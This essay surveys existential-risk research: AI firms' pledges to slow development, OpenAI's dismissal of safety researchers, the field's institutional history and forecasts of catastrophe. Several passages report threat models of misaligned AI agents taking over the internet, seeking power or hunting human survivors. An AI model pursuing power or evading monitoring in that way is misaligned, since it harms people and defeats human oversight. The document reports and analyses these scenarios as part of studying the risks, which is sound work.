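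The objection is stronger against executives. Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and four days after Coxon resigned, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had recently begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and he compared it to studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

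Amodei's plan had three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Democracies would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

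Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He concluded that the industry should not regulate itself. This criticism holds even if Amodei is sincere, because someone with a great deal of money at stake can still sincerely choose a limit on the pace of AI development that suits the company.

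### A six-week delay

An executive's warning is more convincing if the company gives something up to act on it. On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He also called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself, though he still considered a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

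Amodei called a six-week delay substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had gone public eleven days earlier, raising 81 billion dollars. A one-day rise can have many causes, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

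The same report cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that made no progress for six weeks would still achieve as much in the other 46 weeks of the year as it once did in about 92.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the essay but thought it fell far short. The group estimates in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. It believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, the group wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. Amodei and Lifland agree that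 the danger is serious but differ mainly over how long it would take to learn to control a superintelligent system.

### Contracts, shares and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees of an AI company may be the only people who know about a problem, and their contracts often forbid them to describe it, whereas an academic who doubts a published result can usually examine the methods and say so. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. It dropped the condition after journalists reported it.

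The following month, an open letter whose signatories included former OpenAI employees accused AI companies of stifling criticism and retaliating against people who raised safety concerns. The title of The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* indicates that they wanted more than the usual legal safeguards. Whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and training a dangerous model may be legal.

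Staff who resign still need work, and much of the work they are trained for is at the company's competitors. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, whose staff now make similar complaints about Anthropic. Staff who stay have to be careful about whom they speak for. Wang, for example, named her employer but said she was writing in a personal capacity.

In October 2026 the public learned that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, OpenAI accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). The company later called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

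The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

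Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has published neither the information involved nor the rule it says the researchers broke. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Support for the July letter is an unlikely motive. Jasmine Wang had signed it, but so had hundreds of colleagues, and OpenAI had helped write it.

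The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking openly, whatever the reason for them. The three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the firings had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. Employees who don't know exactly what the fired staff did wrong will find it safest to tell outside evaluators as little as possible.

Amodei's embedded evaluators would partly solve this problem, because they could look for themselves instead of relying on an employee to risk telling them. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But an AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily can send them away if it dislikes their findings, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. Amodei has asked governments to make the arrangement compulsory.

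## How existential-risk research became a field

Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI with a public warning in 2024, had earlier worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, one of a few centres that employ people to study possible catastrophes. Such jobs hardly existed before this century. Scientists who warned of disaster were primarily physicists, chemists or biologists, and most worried about a single danger, usually one their own field had discovered or created.

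### The atomic scientists

Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb were the first to organise. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) begins with the bomb project's Chicago team, some of whom stayed in the city after their colleagues left for Los Alamos. In June 1945 they helped produce the Franck report, which argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan and predicted a costly arms race. The government dropped the bombs anyway, and four months later the group published the first issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Many of the same people helped set up a federation in Washington to lobby politicians, while the *Bulletin* stayed in Chicago to educate the public.

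In 1947 the artist Martyl Langsdorf, who had married one of the bomb project's physicists, drew the Doomsday Clock for the cover of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, with its hands at seven minutes to midnight. It was only an illustration until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon and the editor moved the hands to three minutes. The *Bulletin* moved them back to 17 minutes in 1991, the furthest they have been from midnight, and set them at 100 seconds in 2020. The editor, and later a board, chose these settings by judgement rather than by formula, and the clock made that judgement easy for anyone to understand.

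In 1955 Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and others signed a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". Two years later Russell and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, started the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk in private. Participants did background work for the test ban treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the treaty against biological weapons of 1972. Rotblat and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

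Beard and Bronson think such efforts made the world safer. President Kennedy had expected perhaps 25 countries to have nuclear weapons by the end of the 1970s, but only ten have ever built them. Bronson was running the *Bulletin* when the two wrote this, and governments had their own reasons not to build bombs, so the scientists' contribution is hard to estimate.

These campaigners were more interested in removing a danger than in surviving it. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, observe that concerned scientists often opposed measures such as civil defence, partly because these might not work and partly for fear that they would make people more willing to take the risk. The campaigners also had little reason to compare nuclear war with other disasters, though a few writers made the comparison. Isaac Asimov surveyed the possible ends of the world in *A Choice of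 Catastrophes* (1979), the philosopher John Leslie wrote *The End of the World*, and in 2003 Martin Rees gave civilisation about an even chance of surviving the next hundred years.

### One concept for unrelated dangers

Beard and Torres date the field from Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks. Earlier authors had mostly sorted disasters by cause, but Bostrom sorted them into four kinds by how much of humanity's future they would destroy. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but can never develop much further. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation develops but realises only a narrow part of what was possible. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually loses everything worth having.

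This changed which events counted as existential catastrophes. A nuclear war from which humanity recovered would not be one, but a world government that permanently prevented all further progress would be, even if it killed nobody. Bostrom described past wars and epidemics as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" because they had not altered the long-term fate of the species.

Two philosophical views lay behind this. One was transhumanism, which holds that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. The other was a version of utilitarianism in which the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, so adding happy people counts as a gain. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom estimated how large that gain might be. If our local supercluster of galaxies has 10¹³ stars, and the space around each could support 10¹⁰ people, then 10²³ people could live there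 in every century. On this view, the worst thing about extinction is the loss of those future lives, and the deaths of the eight billion people now alive are a tiny part of the total loss.

Someone who rejects both views can still use the concept. An astronomer who tracked asteroids and a virologist who studied flu had little reason to read each other's papers until somebody asked which danger was greater, or which was cheaper to reduce. Comparing the dangers also made it easier to notice what they had in common, such as the famine that could follow either an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. By the time Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *Working together to face humanity’s greatest threats*, people had set up research centres to study such risks "as a class".

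### Four institutes

The first of these centres owed a good deal to luck. James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology, wanted to fund research on the future at Oxford. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* records a story that Bostrom sat next to him at a dinner for the university's donors. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it funded the Future of Humanity Institute for an initial three years. On its first website, the institute said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects".

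The Future of Humanity Institute started with Bostrom and three researchers, who spent much of their time on work other than existential risk. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that they sometimes had to study less relevant topics to pay the bills. A European Union grant supported work on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. Later the reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for a study of whether insurers that all relied on the same disaster models might fail together. But the institute also held a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008, and Bostrom and Ćirković published their book on the subject the same year. The institute turned towards AI when one chapter of another planned book grew into *Superintelligence*.

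The institute was short of money until that book succeeded. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later paid for much of the work on mirror bacteria, granted it £13.3 million, about three times what Martin's school at Oxford, Amlin and private donors had given it in total by 2016. At its peak the institute had around 40 staff.

Seth Baum founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank outside any university, in the United States in 2011. His own papers cover volcanoes and asteroids, the collapse of a scheme to cool the planet artificially and, with the nuclear winter researcher Alan Robock and others, ways of feeding people after a global crop failure.

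The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012, founded by Price, Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype whose money helped to start it. They wanted to lend the university's reputation to subjects that people thought "a bit flakey". This was a practical answer to the reputation trap, because a young researcher who would not dare to study hostile machines alone might do so at an old university, in a centre co-founded by a former president of the Royal Society. The first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been the Oxford institute's administrator. The centre recruited from many fields, and one of its papers was by a philosopher, an ecologist, a disaster lawyer, a geneticist, a conservation biologist and a cosmologist. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported its first conference.

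Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. It has organized meetings and funded research more than it has done research of its own. In 2015 it gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico and awarded its first grants for AI safety, including $1.8 million to researchers at Oxford. Most of the grant money came from Elon Musk. In 2017 the institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar, the site of the recombinant DNA meeting, and in 2023 it published the open letter calling for a pause in AI training.

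### Why Oxford closed its institute

A university can end its arrangement with a research institute that relies on its reputation, as Oxford did when it closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024.

The staff blamed the Faculty of Philosophy, to which the institute belonged. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Staff joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which was how many it had taken to get one small grant into their account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds, and much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. Jan Kulveit, who had led a Covid-19 forecasting project there, was offered money to extend it worldwide, but the university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept. In late 2023 the faculty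 announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Bostrom called it "a death by bureaucracy" in a statement quoted by the Oxford Times, and pointed out that most of the researchers were by then not philosophers.

Oxford has said much less about the closure. In Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a spokesperson praised the institute's "important contribution" but gave no reason for closing it. The chair of the faculty declined to speak to Ough. According to Bostrom, the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

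The best evidence for the university's side therefore comes from people who had worked at the institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used the wrong email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the monthly bill. When the institute asked Open Philanthropy to press the head of the university for more autonomy, the request was badly received. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with Oxford. Sandberg, too, concedes that the institute put too little effort into university politics.

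In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for racist remarks he had made in a 1996 email, which a critic had found and was about to publicise. The university suspended him while it investigated, and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom says the university assured him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The scandal can't have caused the hiring freeze, at least, because the freeze began more than two years earlier.

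Both accounts can be largely true. A former assistant director told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that could improve the world. An administrator who did not share the institute's aims would mainly see the broken rules. Nobody has explained why the faculty chose a freeze over a milder remedy, and only the faculty could.

The Global Priorities Institute, founded in 2018, also had to deal with the philosophy faculty but worked in a more conventional academic style. It was still open when Ough wrote in November 2024, which seemed to show that more tact would have helped, but it closed at the end of July 2025.

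The institute's people and projects have spread widely. Its AI governance team had already become independent in 2021, as the Centre for the Governance of AI. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about extinction, grew out of a project that Katja Grace and others began at the institute. Toby Ord moved to another part of Oxford to work on AI governance, Anders Sandberg joined a new centre for the study of the long-term future, and Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI. Others work for AI companies, think tanks and governments.

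### Three waves

Beard and Torres divide the field's history up to 2020 into three "waves", each with its own values and methods. The first, transhumanist wave began with Bostrom. Its members usually studied one danger at a time, tracing it from its cause to the final catastrophe, much as the nuclear winter researchers had done. They also favored arguments about our place in history.

The best known of these is the doomsday argument, which Leslie defended at length. It treats each of us as a random pick from everyone who will ever live. Up to about 100 billion people have lived so far. If there will be 200 billion in total, the chance of being any particular one of them is 500 times higher than if there will be 100 trillion. So someone who considered only these two totals, and initially gave the smaller one a 1 percent probability, should raise it to about 83 percent. Beard and Torres report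 that people in the field widely accept such arguments and that outsiders generally don't.

The second wave came with effective altruism, which grew quickly after 2009 and brought money and recruits to the field. Its members did not have to be transhumanists. Many were persuaded by longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because most of the people who will ever live have yet to be born. They chose problems by asking how important, neglected and tractable each one was. This method can favour the less likely of two dangers, because an extra researcher may achieve more by joining ten people working on one than ten thousand working on the other. Such reasoning led many of them to work on AI and engineered pandemics. They were also more willing than most academics to quantify uncertain dangers.

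Researchers in the third wave drew on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Disaster specialists distinguish a hazard from people's vulnerability and exposure to it. In a huge volcanic eruption, the eruption is the hazard, a food supply that fails in the cold is the vulnerability, and the loss of sunlight that connects them is the exposure. Hin-Yan Liu and two colleagues in Copenhagen argued that a society can become so fragile that even a small shock destroys it, and called such endings "boring apocalypses". Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, complained that the field preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden and involve impressive technology, to slow ones such as soil erosion and water shortages. Many third-wave researchers care more about harm to living people than about the size of a future civilisation.

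The scheme describes ideas better than it describes people or dates. Beard and Torres partly acknowledge this, saying that the waves overlap, that none replaced another and that many scholars have moved between them. Bostrom wrote the founding paper of the first wave, supplied much of the second wave's reasoning and contributed to the third with a 2019 paper on how new technologies could make civilisation vulnerable. Sandberg, a transhumanist, joined the board of an organisation that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. The third wave's interest in connected systems is also older than the field. In 1972, *The Limits to Growth*, a report for an international group, the Club of Rome, modelled population, pollution, industry and food together.

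Beard and Torres took part in the history they describe. Beard worked at the Cambridge centre, where much of the third wave's research took place, and Torres, once a longtermist, had become a critic of longtermism. Their account ends with the approach they prefer. This is a good reason to compare it with evidence that others have collected, though it doesn't make the account wrong.

### Counting the papers

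Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence of this kind in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, though they are insiders too. Several have worked at the Cambridge centre, and Open Philanthropy paid for the study. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic publications, and found 3,437 documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk".

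The team compared the documents' reference lists to see which belonged together, since two documents that cite many of the same sources probably deal with similar questions. The method gives less weight to widely cited sources, because sharing one is weaker evidence of similarity. A book cited by fifty documents adds a fiftieth to the link between any two of them, while a paper cited by only two adds a half. Software then grouped the documents into clusters. Roughly half the documents had too little in common with the rest to be included. The team also voted to discard clusters that used "existential risk" in an unrelated sense, such as the risk that an illness poses to one patient.

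This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters. One contains the field's founding texts. The others cover AI, climate change, pandemics, governance, biotechnology, food supply after a disaster, transhumanism, risk management and how people reason about risk. The number of publications per year rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, doubling every slightly more than three years on average. Some of these publications only mention the phrases in passing, but a separate list that researchers had compiled by hand shows the same trend.

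The clusters partly support the idea of three waves. Founding texts and governance dominated until 2010. Research on food supply appeared in 2015, and the subjects became more varied, as Beard and Torres would expect. But AI, the main concern of the first two waves, still accounts for about a quarter of each year's publications, and Jehn and colleagues think the focus on it has intensified.

The field remains narrow in other ways. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute about 60 percent of the publications. Judging by first names, about 75 percent of authors are men, as are all ten of the most prolific. No journal covers the whole field. *Futures* comes closest, but only the cluster of founding texts uses it much.

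A search for two phrases finds the people who use them, and many experts on catastrophe don't.

| Danger | In the review | What the search mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI | The largest subject | Technical work that appears on internet forums instead of in journals |
| Climate change | A close second | Climate scientists' and economists' own work on extreme warming |
| Nuclear war | A few papers and no cluster | Decades of research on nuclear war and nuclear winter |
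| Asteroids | Almost nothing | Decades of astronomy |
| Ecological collapse | A few papers | A large body of work by ecologists |

The most striking gap is nuclear war, the danger that first led scientists to organise. In United Nations documents, 69 percent of references to threats to human existence concern nuclear war. Researchers had studied it for more than half a century before Bostrom's term appeared, and they did not need a new name for it. The search even missed one of Jehn's own papers, on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, because it contains neither phrase. The review is therefore a good guide to a community and its habits, but it greatly understates the amount of research on the dangers themselves.

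### Discipline, movement or label?

Whether existential-risk research is a discipline, a movement or only a label depends on what those words mean. A discipline has agreed methods for settling disputes, along with journals, degrees and permanent jobs that would survive the loss of any one founder or donor. A movement recruits people and raises money to achieve a goal in the world. If existential risk were only a label, the people using it would have little in common except the term itself.

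By these standards, existential-risk research is not yet a discipline. Researchers share a question but disagree about how to answer it, and sometimes about what "existential" means. A few universities, including Copenhagen and Harvard, have offered courses on the subject, but there is no standard training. Two of the field's best-known institutes have closed since 2024. Jehn and colleagues call the field "firmly established" because of the number of papers and the range of their subjects, but both could also grow because the phrase "existential risk" is fashionable.

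Existential-risk research is more than a label, though. About a thousand documents share enough citations for software to group them, and papers in most of the clusters cite the founding texts. "Label" is most accurate at the edges of the field, as in the pandemic cluster, where most authors use "existential risk" loosely to mean a very serious danger and would probably have written much the same papers without the term.

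"Movement" describes the centre of the field fairly well. Sandberg says openly that the Oxford institute's work included persuading others that a topic mattered, setting up organisations and helping direct money to them. Beard and Torres thought in 2020 that a large share of the field's scholars, perhaps a clear majority, were effective altruists and longtermists. The atomic scientists were also a movement, but most of them had a discipline to go back to. A physicist who left Pugwash still had colleagues who could judge the physics without sharing the politics. Someone trained only in existential risk has fewer such colleagues and depends more on people who already agree that the subject matters.

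## Stating probabilities and withholding information

People who study existential risk put probabilities on events that have never happened and keep some of what they learn to themselves, both of which are unusual in science. Their most quoted probabilities come from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at one in six and attributes more than half of that risk to AI.

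### Where the numbers come from

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. They rated ten methods for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness to policymakers. Every method did badly on at least one criterion, and the methods that were easiest to use were mostly among the weakest.

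The simplest way to estimate a probability is to count past events, which works tolerably well for asteroids. If an event has never happened, researchers can break it into steps and multiply the probabilities. Joe Carlsmith did this for AI, as Hadshar explains in a summary of later forecasts. He gave a 65 percent chance that people will be able to build AI systems capable of seeking power, 80 percent that they will have strong incentives to, 40 percent that safe versions will be much harder to build, and 65 percent that some systems will then seek power in ways that do enormous damage. The product is about 14 percent. Lowering every figure by ten points would make it 6 percent, and raising every figure by ten points would make it 25 percent.

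Beard and colleagues call simple calculations of this kind toy models and rate them low for rigour. They cite the dispute over bird flu experiments, in which two sides used the same model and reached answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million. More elaborate models, such as those used for climate or epidemics, do better, but few small research groups can adapt them competently.

Nearly half of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion. Surveys average many opinions, but this cancels out errors only if the errors are independent. Experts who go to the same conferences and read the same papers may all be wrong in the same direction, and surveying more of them won't correct that.

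Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to use structured methods more often, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons and then estimate again. Careful questioning can also help. When David Manheim asked specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended to say it couldn't happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why not, then had them describe what such a disease would be like, after which only one still called it impossible.

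They criticized the field most harshly for how it used its numbers. Researchers went on citing poor estimates when better ones existed, and seldom said how uncertain those estimates were, because admitting doubt makes an estimate less impressive. Several publications cited a 2006 working paper that its author had never published and that was no longer online.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was an attempt to produce better estimates. About half of its 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate or biological risks. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in scored tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had identified such people, ran it with the economist Ezra Karger and others.

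Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. After a few hundred questions, the good forecasters stand out. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledged that this method suits existential risk badly because feedback comes so slowly. We would also learn almost nothing from the feedback. Suppose that one forecaster gives a 3 percent chance of extinction by 2100, another gives 0.38 percent, and we trust them equally. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be able to score the forecasts, and if it survives, our confidence in the second forecaster should rise only from 50 percent to 50.7 percent.

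The organisers therefore promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the other participants' answers. They also gave cash to participants whose teammates found their explanations most useful.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and could revise their answers. Next, the organisers merged the two kinds of team for more argument, and finally showed each team what the others had written. Participants wrote more than five million words in all.

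"Catastrophe" meant the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.5% |
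| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The experts and superforecasters agreed about asteroids and other natural dangers, whose past frequency can be counted. They disagreed most about AI, which has no such record and which the experts considered more dangerous. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests this is because an AI could hunt down the survivors.

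### Why few people changed their minds

During the tournament, the experts' median for extinction caused by AI fell from 6 to 3 percent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. The gap in percentage points halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times as high. The narrowing may also overstate the effect of the arguments. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left.

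Some of the discussion was poor. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says an expert would cite Ord's book and a superforecaster would ask why anyone should trust "one random philosopher's beliefs". Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought 59 questions spread everyone too thinly. Another participant spent 90 minutes on one forecast, then waited so long for comments that they forgot their reasoning.

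Better discussion might not have helped much. In a follow-up project, 22 people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on AI alone. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. By the end they largely understood each other's arguments, but hardly anyone had changed their estimate. They also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer, but the best one they found could be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

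The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or a comparable disaster within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. So most of these sceptics also thought AI was dangerous, but they expected the danger to come later.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer the psychological explanation that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody can soon prove them wrong. As this explanation predicts, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. But someone who expects slow progress followed by a sudden leap would make the same pattern of forecasts,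 so the pattern doesn't prove bias.

### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the shorter-range questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on them.

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance, and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four tests of AI, experts had given the actual results an average probability of about 25 percent, and superforecasters about 10 percent. But both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected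 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts seem to have expected faster change in general, which would explain why they were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about carbon removal.

Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued the existing trend. Such a formula is hard to beat when questions concern rare events or things that change slowly, as many of these did, but an ability to extend trends is of little use for predicting a break in one. Accuracy on short-range questions also did not help identify whose extinction forecasts to believe, because the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate.

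The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters about AI. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. The survey defined this as an affordable system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical job. If the panel did reach that agreement, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

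People often shorten this to "experts expect general AI by 2050", but an expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of it by 2050 at only 40 percent (half of 80). The question is also about what a panel will say, which is easy to misreport. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first report on the panel after critics found an error in how it had handled a question framed this way.

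The panel's experts forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluator METR reported a model that had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

### What the numbers are good for

Without numbers, people can agree that a risk is "high" when one means 2 percent and another means 40. Numbers also show which disagreements matter. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether faster science is worth having if it also helps terrorists engineer viruses sooner. Using the tournament's forecasts, he finds that better health and higher incomes easily outweigh the expected deaths from ordinary engineered pandemics, whether the experts or the superforecasters are right.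 Their disagreement affects the answer only when he includes the end of civilisation, because the yearly risk of extinction implied by the experts' forecasts is about 140 times that implied by the superforecasters'.

The two groups' figures can also lead to the same decision. Among 8 billion people, a 0.38 percent chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and a 3 percent chance to 240 million. If preventing one death is worth 10 million dollars, removing a hundredth of the risk would be worth about 3 trillion dollars by the lower figure and 24 trillion by the higher. Either figure would justify a 100-billion-dollar programme that achieved this reduction. Both groups also gave AI the largest share when asked how they would spend an extra 10,000 dollars on preventing extinction.

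But this agreement depends on the lower figure being roughly right, and no base rate exists to check it against. When Karger's experiment showed people a list of rare events and their odds, the public's estimate of extinction from AI fell from 2 percent to one in 30 million. At that probability, removing a hundredth of the risk is worth about 27 million dollars, so the 100-billion-dollar programme would be far too expensive. The lower estimate isn't necessarily better, since several people simply chose the smallest odds on the list, whatever they were. Nobody has tried the same experiment on the experts or the superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. Until someone does, the 8 in "0.38 percent" is meaningless and even the 3 may not mean much.

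The choice of experts matters too. About 42 percent of the experts in the tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. People who already feared extinction had more reason to spend months arguing about it. Superforecasters are also a small group who often talk to one another. They did better at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting what other superforecasters would say, which is weak evidence that they know more about extinction.

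The tournament is therefore better evidence of what two groups believed in 2022 than of how likely extinction is. A government could reasonably use it to justify research and cheap precautions, but it would be a poor basis for choosing between two expensive policies whose merits depend on whether the risk is 0.4 or 3 percent.

### When to keep a finding private

The tournament's organisers left out one of the most obvious questions, how likely engineered pathogens are to kill more than a tenth of humanity, because their funders worried about information hazards. A probability alone would not help a terrorist, but participants had to explain their reasoning, and a discussion of how pathogens could kill 800 million people might contain useful ideas. The organisers later asked the question in a separate survey without discussion. The superforecasters' median estimate was a 0.8 percent chance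 by 2100.

Such decisions also rest on comparing benefits with harms. Suppose that publishing a discovery about a virus would save 1,000 lives through better vaccines, but might also help someone start a pandemic that kills 100 million. Suppose also that sharing it only with selected experts would keep 80 percent of the benefit and a tenth of the risk. The table shows the lives saved minus the expected deaths.

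| Chance that full publication leads to the pandemic | Publish in full | Share with selected experts | Tell nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | +900 | +790 | 0 |
| 1 in 50,000 | −1,000 | +600 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −99,000 | −9,200 | 0 |

Each row has a different best choice, so the decision depends on a probability nobody can measure. Someone who isn't sure which row applies will usually lean towards secrecy, because the largest possible loss is a hundred times the largest possible gain.

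A dangerous discovery is also more likely to be published when more laboratories make it. If ten laboratories make the same discovery, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one will do so is about 65 percent. Bostrom and two colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse. It gives laboratories a reason to consult one another before publishing, even if each trusts its own judgement.

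But secrecy rarely lasts. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that attempts to keep science secret succeed for "perhaps half a decade". In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Two graduate students built a similar model within about six months, and OpenAI released its own that November. A delay can still help if people use it to prepare a defence, and Clancy thinks a few years could matter a great deal if AI is about to transform biology.

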